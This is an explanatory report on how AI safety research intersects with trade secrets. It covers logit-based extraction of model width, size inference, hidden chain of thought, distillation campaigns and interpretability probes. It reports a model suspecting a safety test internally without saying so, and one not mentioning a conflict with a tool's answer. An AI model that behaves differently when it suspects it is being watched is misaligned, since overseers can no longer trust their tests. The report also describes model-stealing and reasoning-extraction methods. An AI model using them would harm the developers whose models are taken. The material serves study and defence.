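# Safety research and trade secrets at AI companies: what publication reveals and how firms handle it

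## What do AI companies keep secret, and why does safety research touch it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. They also do safety research on these models, which includes testing them for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests, monitoring them in use and studying why they behave as they do. The companies keep much of how they design and train the models secret. Proprietary information is knowledge that a firm keeps from rivals because it gives a commercial advantage. Sharing a safety result can reveal some of this information, since the result may make sense only to a reader who knows how the model works or how the company trained it. The exposure of a piece of safety research is the amount of proprietary information the firm reveals by publishing or sharing it.

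### How companies build a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of many simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The weights hold what the model has learned, and a large model has many billions of them. When someone types a question, each layer combines the incoming numbers with its weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

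The architecture is the structure of the network, including the number, width and type of its layers and how they connect. Most leading models are transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field. A transformer has an "attention" mechanism, which lets the model give some parts of the text more importance than others.

Developers first collect text from the internet and other sources, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or poor material. In pre-training, the model predicts this text piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human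 preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. The training recipe consists of the data, objectives, reward signals, stages and settings.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This takes extra computing power each time someone uses the model, but it lets the model solve harder problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, and less from model size. Developers also do much of their safety training in post-training, so much of the work that makes a model behave well happens at the same stage as work that now makes it more capable.

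Finally, the developer decides how to release the model. Anyone can download and study the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and outsiders send it text and receive text back. Even a developer that releases the weights may not disclose the training data or much of the recipe.

### Seven things a developer may want to keep private

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give the fullest list of developer secrets in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They name seven kinds of information and present the list as a set of plausible incentives for secrecy, not all of which will apply to every company.

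| What the developer withholds | What it includes | The commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the trained model | A rival with a copy has the finished product without the cost of training it |
| Architecture | The type of network, and the number, size and kinds of its layers | A better design gets more performance from the same computing power |
| Training details | The algorithms and engineering behind pre-training and fine-tuning | Rivals would gain the same efficiency for nothing |
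| Training datasets | Collected text, human feedback, user data from the firm's other services | Good data costs a lot to assemble, and rivals cannot get some of it at all |
| Model versions | Exactly which version a tester or customer is using | A precise description can give away the architecture or later improvements |
| Sampling procedures | How the system generates its output at the time of use | These methods have become a source of better performance |
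| Safeguards | The guardrails on a model, and how they work | Sturdier safeguards let a firm deploy a model more widely |

Large sums of money are at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a firm that kept eight months of improvements to itself could match a rival's model with half the computing power. Even a single technique can be valuable. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the attention step, had a claimed speed-up of 7.6 times, and every competitor could use it because its inventors published it.

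The reasons for keeping weights secret also apply to activations and other internals if an outsider could use them to reconstruct the model. Secrecy about model versions is the most concerning item on the list, because companies have an incentive to show evaluators a well-behaved version and sell customers a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let a tester confirm that two models are the same without learning anything else about them.

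### Why publication ends a trade secret

The law also protects some proprietary information as trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes much the same test as the common basis of trade secret law internationally.

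This protection has no time limit, but according to USPTO's *Trade secret policy*, a trade secret ceases to exist if any element of the definition is no longer met. The leading American case on this point, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), concerned safety data. A pesticide maker objected to the use and disclosure of health, safety and environmental studies it had submitted to a regulator. The Court accepted that such studies could be trade secrets and therefore property. It also held that an owner who publicly discloses a secret loses the property right in it, even if the data remain useful to the owner, because the value of the right lay in keeping competitors out.

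WIPO notes that a company can share a secret with a partner under a confidentiality agreement and keep its protection, but the company has no such control over the readers of a research paper. The law does not stop competitors from reasoning backwards from a paper either, since the U.S. Code excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means". A firm could therefore lose a secret training method by publishing a safety paper that never states the method but lets a competent engineer deduce it. Knowledge of what did not work can also be a trade secret, according to WIPO, because it saves a competitor from trying the same thing, and safety research produces a lot of this knowledge.

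AI companies do sue over trade secrets. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributed the popularity of these suits to competition for engineers and the relative scarcity of other intellectual property protection for AI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued OpenAI over an engineer who had allegedly disclosed xAI's reinforcement learning and post-training techniques for Grok 4 while interviewing there. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026), xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets or that it did more than passively receive them. Both grounds are consistent with a post-training technique being a trade secret.

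### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Leading developers once routinely published most of this information. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the model's number of layers (96), width (12,288) and total number of parameters (175 billion). It also gives the batch size and learning rate, two settings that govern how training proceeds. It lists the datasets and their shares of the training mix, with 60% coming from a filtered crawl of the web, and the total amount of training text, 300 billion tokens. It also discloses that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, so readers could take this into account when judging the model's scores. Retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers tried to measure how far the leak had inflated those scores.

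OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a transformer, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details about architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report nevertheless includes a long system card, which is a company's account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

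Critics mocked OpenAI's name, and Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that a 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the general criticism by saying that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake, because very powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away. But he also conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). This is unusually direct evidence that competition weighed more than safety in the company's two stated reasons for secrecy.

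OpenAI later became somewhat more open again. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not everyone there agreed and that the issue was not the highest priority (Fortune, 2025). That August OpenAI released two open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes their architecture in the kind of detail the company used to publish, including the number of attention heads in each layer.

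The industry's main products remained closed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators in December 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The average total score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41, but several indicators had also become stricter, so the fall overstates any change in the companies' behaviour. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), finds that companies are most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens after release. They tend to disclose the results of capability and risk tests but say less about the methods. Developers that release their models' weights can still be opaque about the rest, as with DeepSeek, which scored 32, and Alibaba, which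 scored 26.

### Three reasons for silence

A company may withhold a technical detail because rivals could copy it, because attackers could use it, or because it would embarrass the firm or invite a lawsuit. People who argue about secrecy often don't separate these reasons, and neither do companies. One omission can serve all three. In Bucknall and colleagues' entry on safeguards, a leaked description could help competitors build deployable products, help users bypass the protections, and damage the firm's reputation when users succeed. Secrecy about training data protects something expensive to gather and also makes a developer harder to sue for copyright infringement. Mollman raised legal liability as a possible further motive for the silence about GPT-4.

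Whom a firm can share a detail with depends on why it keeps the detail secret. If it fears copying, it can still show the detail to an academic or a government tester who promises confidentiality, and the need for secrecy fades as competitors catch up. If it fears attack, it may be able to confide in a competitor, which faces the same attackers. If it fears embarrassment, it will especially want to avoid independent testers, and its secrecy is the hardest to justify. This report is about copying by rivals. The other two reasons matter where a company cites them alongside copying, or where critics suspect that they are the real motive.

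### Where safety research meets the secret

For a safety method to be of use beyond the firm that invented it, other people have to be able to apply it and to check that it works. Both require detail, and the detail may be the secret. Bucknall and colleagues set the developer's list of secrets beside a list of what outside evaluators need, and the two overlap heavily. Evaluators may need to know the exact model version. They may need the training data, the model's internals, and some account of its architecture and training to form a hypothesis about why it misbehaved. (Evaluators have secrets of their own, such as unpublished test questions, which complicates any exchange.)

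Missing detail about training data can make a conclusion unreliable. For example, researchers reported that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. A public web forum has a thread full of animals drawn in TikZ, so without the training data, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had worked out the drawing through general reasoning or adapted something it had seen. The same doubt arises when a model shows a dangerous ability or appears to lack one.

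Companies can fairly reply that this knowledge was expensive to acquire. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which argues that regulators should see more, accepts that models and firms' methods for developing and evaluating them are legitimate trade secrets. It responds that other high-stakes industries let regulators verify claims under confidentiality rules. That could satisfy a regulator, but it does less for a researcher at another company who wants to use a firm's methods, because that researcher works for a competitor.

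The GPT-4 report contains an early case of safety research that involves trade secrets. OpenAI wanted to forecast a model's abilities before training it, which it described as important for safety. It trained small models with up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4 and fitted their prediction error to the equation L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the error, C is the computing power and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. But the published graph hides the actual amounts of computing power by showing them only as fractions of GPT-4's, and the test text came from OpenAI's internal code. Another laboratory can fit the same equation to its own models, but it cannot rerun OpenAI's forecast or find out how much of the success depended on training methods that the report leaves out.

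## What can a rival learn from a model's outputs and written reasoning?

OpenAI left GPT-4's size and design out of its report but sold access to the model. Customers usually reach a closed model through an API, which connects their own software to it. Some APIs returned a few numbers with each answer, which developers used to steer or measure the model. In March 2024 two research groups independently showed that an outsider could use these numbers to work out part of a model's architecture, sometimes for a few dollars.

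### How output scores gave away a model's width

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. Just before it chooses, the network has boiled down the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector by a large table of weights, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The calculation of the scores is

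z = W g

where g is the hidden vector (h numbers), W is the last layer's table of weights (l rows and h columns) and z is the list of l scores, one for each token.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the fact that h is much smaller than l. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Every prompt yields 100,000 scores, but the model computes all of them from only 4,096 numbers, so each list of scores is a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of W. If an outsider collects the lists for 5,000 different prompts and makes each list a column in a table, the first 4,096 columns will almost certainly be independent of one another, and every later column will be a weighted sum of them. The table's rank, which is its number of independent columns, is therefore 4,096, the model's width.

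For each prompt, the outsider needs scores for only some of the 100,000 tokens. Any selection somewhat larger than the width is enough, so 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens would work, which takes 25 million scores instead of 500 million. The same calculation recovers W itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

Computers round the scores, so in practice no column is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes to a table. The contributions are large up to the model's width and then drop sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method found the width to within one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, and the researchers showed that this model uses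 only 757 of its dimensions.

No company handed out full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of tokens they wanted to encourage or suppress. Together these two features were enough. An outsider could add a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which lifted them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice, R. The difference between the true scores of token i and token R is then

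z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

where y stands for the log-probabilities that the API reported. Each query revealed four scores in this way, so 25,000 queries gave the full list for one prompt. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at the same time. For a model with the dimensions in the example, they put the price of collecting enough full lists at $512, or $2,724 if the API's answers varied from one call to the next, as OpenAI's did.

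Carlini and colleagues ran their method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

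OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Publishing the first three did no harm because OpenAI had already retired those models, but it asked the researchers not to publish the other two. They agreed and deleted the data. The agreement did not cover everyone who could do the calculation. Finlayson and colleagues had meanwhile estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, and they published that estimate.

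The width of one model is a modest secret. It tends to go with the total number of parameters, so a competitor can use it to guess a model's size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though, and their method cannot reach the layers beneath it, because those include steps that are not simple multiplication. It also says nothing about the training recipe. (A paper that describes a model's activations can give away the same number without a single query.)

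### Closing the leak, and what evaluators lost

The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They warned the affected companies that December and waited 90 days. According to the web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google then changed its API and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to use logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. The attack is still possible without that combination, but about ten times more expensive. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

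Outside evaluators can use the answer probabilities that companies now restrict. With them, an evaluator does not have to ask the same question many times to get a reliable average, and some standard measures of accuracy require them. Bucknall and colleagues list these uses, and also note that developers may withhold the probabilities for fear of revealing a model's architecture. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies should treat this leak of information as a feature, because the set of score lists that a model can produce works as a signature. Customers could use it to check which model they were paying for and whether the company had changed it without telling them.

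Part of the leak remained in June 2025, when *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. A user could keep raising the bias on any other token until the model chose it, then calculate that token's log-probability from the bias required. Researchers are still refining both attack and defence. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) points out that the measured rank can overstate how much information the hidden vector carries if the model passes it through a narrower layer first. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes using a secret key to alter the scores slightly so that the telltale drop disappears.

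A rival can also use log-probabilities to learn about how a company runs its models. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, presented by Zhang, Rando and colleagues at a 2026 conference, showed that 20 log-probabilities from a single query are enough to identify the number format a model uses for its scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. A format with fewer bits takes less memory, so the format is a small clue about engineering choices.

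### Estimating size from text alone

A later method, described in Nikolić's *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026), needs no scores. It estimates a model's size from how well the model completes sentences from famous texts. Larger models memorize more of their training text, and nearly every model has trained on texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, so differences in performance should mostly reflect size. Nikolić tested models on 37 such texts, with about 123,000 prompts per model, and fitted a curve to 19 open models of known size. He then checked the method on 16 open "mixture-of-experts" models, in which only part of the network works on each token. For these he claimed only a minimum size, which was below the true size in all 16 cases but ranged from 11% to 86% of it. For closed models, he estimated minimums of 433 billion parameters for Claude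 Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts. A model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it cannot deduce the year in which a small museum opened. It has to store that fact, which takes parameters. Li tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. The resulting estimates have a likely error of about a factor of three in either direction. They put GPT-5.4 at 1.1 trillion parameters (range 334 billion to 3.4 trillion) and Opus 4.6 at 1.6 trillion (range 503 billion to 5.1 trillion), both compatible with Nikolić's minimums. The method can also fail badly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored as if it were a fraction of the size of Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to how often it declines to answer.

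The same questions give some evidence about which releases come from a new training run. Models that share weights often make the same mistake about an obscure fact, while unrelated models almost never do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong. Successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 agreed on fewer than 10%, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model or changed it substantially each time. The comparisons rest on a few dozen shared mistakes at most, so the evidence is only suggestive. One result can be checked, because Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.1 as an update of Opus 4, and Li classed it the same way. Identifying a model that is already known is much easier. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security research, cites a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges.

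A rival can therefore roughly estimate a closed model's size and make an informed guess about which earlier models it derives from. This is useful market intelligence but would not help the rival much in building a better model, though training on the closed model's outputs might.

### Why companies hide the chain of thought

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. It published the full reasoning for a few example problems, but users saw only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the reasons as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring", but does not say how much each counted.

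OpenAI hoped to monitor the chain of thought for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This works only if the model writes its reasoning freely, because training the reasoning to be polite and comply with policy might teach the model to leave the warning signs out. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the reasoning in this way, and it did not want to show the untrained reasoning to the public. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. One was that customers paid for reasoning tokens they could not see, as the developer Simon Willison immediately complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

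Hiding the reasoning has since become normal practice. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned to API customers in July 2026. All three had stopped sending the reasoning as plain text. They sent the full reasoning encrypted, sometimes with a readable summary. The customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next request, so the model can continue from it without the company having to store it. The researchers found a way to recover the hidden text from all three services, which stopped working after they reported it.

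### How distillation works

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a weaker "student" to predict those answers token by token. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or need to know its architecture, so distillation can transfer an ability without revealing how the teacher was built.

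A rival can learn only a limited amount from a model's answers alone. *From Models to Services* cites a study which found that models trained to imitate another model mostly picked up its style and rarely its knowledge or capabilities. A chain of thought provides much more to learn from. If the training data includes the working for a mathematics problem, the imitating model is trained to predict every intermediate step, so it practises breaking down the problem as well as stating the answer. With only the result, it would have to find the method itself.

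Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team sent 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which returned answers and summaries of its reasoning. The team trained a separate model to guess the full reasoning from these, then trained a small open model on the guesses. The small model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% when it was trained on the answers alone. The result shows that a summary can reveal some of what the company meant to hide, but the student model was small and the subject narrow, so the experiment doesn't show how much a leading developer would gain.

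A strong model can also help a rival train its own model without supplying text to imitate. It can write the practice tasks, and it can grade the rival model's outputs to provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

### The accusations and the replies

American companies say Chinese competitors have done all of this on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports speculation that distillation was behind DeepSeek's rapid progress in 2025 and the Kimi K3 model in 2026. According to the legal and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest model outputs.

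Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, contains the most detailed allegations. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China.

| Company accused | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
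|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision; later, Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by software agents |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it directly targeted the hidden reasoning. The company prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It describes these records in its post but does not reproduce them, so readers must largely trust its attribution.

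In June 2026 Reuters reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accused six firms, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic separately reported further campaigns by seven China-based laboratories since February, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

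According to the same article, China called the American claims "unfounded accusations", said the whole industry uses distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". These replies defend distillation, but the American complaint is mainly about false accounts and evaded restrictions. Critics can also accuse the American firms of hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware notes that those firms trained on pirated books and scraped articles, and relays a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, used a Moonshot model to generate early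 training data.

Even if every figure is right, the figures count exchanges, not what the companies gained from them. EconoTimes likewise points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector owes to distillation. Panfilov and colleagues offer one piece of technical evidence. When they gave Kimi K3 a short fragment of Claude's hidden reasoning to start from, its style shifted towards Claude's, and in some cases its answer was almost identical. They present this result as exploratory. It is consistent with Moonshot having trained on Claude's reasoning, but falls well short of proving it.

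Distillation is also hard to stop. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A company that can't control its outputs after selling them has a strong reason to release less.

### What outside researchers lose

Monitorability researchers study how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. In a typical test, they give the model a task on which it could cheat and check from its actions whether it did. They then give the chain of thought to a monitor, which may be a person or another model, and count how many of the cheating runs it catches. For comparison, they give a second monitor only the actions. Outsiders who test a closed model can check its actions for cheating and run the actions-only monitor, but they cannot test the first monitor because they do not have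 the chain of thought.

A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning because the model that writes it may drop an incriminating sentence or turn a garbled passage into clear prose. Researchers can study open-weight models, which show their reasoning in full, but the findings may not carry over to closed models. Panfilov and colleagues recovered the hidden text and found that hard-to-read reasoning seemed more common in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. This matters to anyone who relies on reading the chain of thought, and the researchers learned it only by getting around the companies' protections.

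Defences against distillation may add to the difficulty for outside researchers. Anthropic says it now looks for prompts designed to draw out a chain of thought, and has tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because distillers often exploited them. A university group that asks a model thousands of times to explain its reasoning could look much like a distiller. Companies may also release less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from industry. One expected companies to keep their strongest models to themselves, partly for fear of distillation, and to sell smaller models distilled from them. Outsiders would then have no access to the models that most need checking.

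The companies' best reply is that secrecy protects what the researchers want to study. A firm that showed raw reasoning to the public would come under pressure to train its models to clean it up. Such training could make the chain of thought less informative, a danger for which Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Companies can also reply that they test the monitorability of their own models and publish the results, as in the Baker study, and that they give selected outsiders access. In a joint study with OpenAI in 2025, Apollo Research examined raw reasoning from the o3 model and reported odd, hard-to-read language of the kind that Panfilov's team later found in GPT-5.

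These replies address part of the complaint. Concern about public pressure is a reason to hide reasoning from customers, but not from researchers who promise confidentiality. Outsiders can read a company's conclusions in its published evaluations, but they cannot test another monitor on the reasoning itself or search it for kinds of misbehaviour the company did not consider. Selected evaluators can do both if the company agrees.

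The risk of copying depends on how much text a rival has. The distillation experiment used 10,000 prompts, and the campaigns that Anthropic described were at least 15 times larger, so a few hundred traces released for research would be of little use as training data. But Panfilov and colleagues note that a chain of thought can expose the techniques used to train a model, and an expert might need only a few examples to recognise a technique.

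## Why are methods that read a model's internals hard to publish?

A chain of thought contains only what a model writes down. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model did not use the affair as blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated the model's activations into English and got phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, so a company that reads only the text could draw the wrong conclusion.

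Researchers call the study of a model's inner workings interpretability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was becoming very hard and would require new interpretability techniques. Only the company that owns a closed model has its weights and activations, so it has to do most of this research itself or give outsiders access. When it publishes the results, it has to explain where in the model it looked, and it can't do that precisely without describing the architecture.

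### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In a standard transformer, the list of activations that passes from one layer to the next always has the same length, called the model's width.

To build a probe that detects harmful requests, researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless text and run them through the model. At a chosen layer, l, they record the list of numbers, h. They then find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups in the formula

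score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w · h means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding the results. The sigmoid function turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the request or send it to a slower, more thorough check. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed h to answer.

Google uses probes in its Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the average in a very long prompt. It missed 99% of the attacks the researchers hid in long prompts. A version that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest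 average missed 3%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic probe for detecting conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads every layer of the model at once, because it performed worse with fewer layers. They ran it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. It passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of requests. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran the larger classifier on everything.

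### What a probe reveals about the model

The weights w contain one number for each number in h, so anyone who has w can count its entries to get the model's width, which outsiders once recovered from output scores. The layer number gives a minimum depth. If a company says that its probe reads layer 53, the model has at least 53 layers, and if it adds that this layer is two-thirds of the way through, the model has about 80.

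Width and depth together give an estimate of a model's size. Each layer of a standard transformer contains four tables of width × width weights for the attention step. The rest of the layer expands the list to four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes two tables of 4 × width² weights each. The total is 12 × width² per layer, so

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For an invented model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this rule gives 12 × 80 × 8,192², or about 64 billion parameters. For GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, it gives 174 billion, close to the true figure of 175 billion. A rival who knew only the invented model's width and that it had at least 53 layers could calculate a minimum of 43 billion. A probe like Anthropic's would reveal more, because it has one block of weights per layer and a reader could count the blocks.

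The rule assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative versions of its second part, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If the invented model had 16 full-size experts in every layer, it would have about 709 billion parameters, eleven times the estimate, but h would be the same length. Real experts are often smaller, so a rival would need to know both their number and their size to correct the estimate. For a mixture-of-experts model, a rival may do better with an estimate based on the model's knowledge of obscure facts.

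### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers have trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a large set of features without any labels, and researchers look afterwards at what the features mean. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that works as follows:

1. An encoder multiplies the activation h by a large table of weights, which gives a strength for each of n possible features.
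2. The autoencoder keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies the remaining strengths by a second table to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h.
4. Training adjusts both tables to reduce the squared difference between h and ĥ.

Only a few features can be active at once, so each tends to represent something specific. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

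The method needs a huge number of activations. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens of text. Each of the autoencoder's two tables has one entry for every combination of a feature and a number in the activation vector h. Anyone with the file could divide the number of entries in either table by 16 million to get GPT-4's width.

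Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026, first released in 2024). The company has since linked features into attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate a case in which a rigged calculation tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph indicated that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied mainly on that earlier answer. Making such a graph requires both activations and gradients from more than one layer.

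### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers still have to interpret a feature or an attribution graph. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns an activation directly into readable text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method in terms of three copies of the same model. The first copy is the target, the model under study, and its weights stay fixed. The second, the activation verbalizer, receives one activation from the target and writes a description of it in English. The third, the activation reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average of

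‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the information in it.

Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had another Claude model write summaries of many short texts. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to recreate that activation from the summary. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to better reconstructions. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, reconstructions scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 with the finished NLAs.

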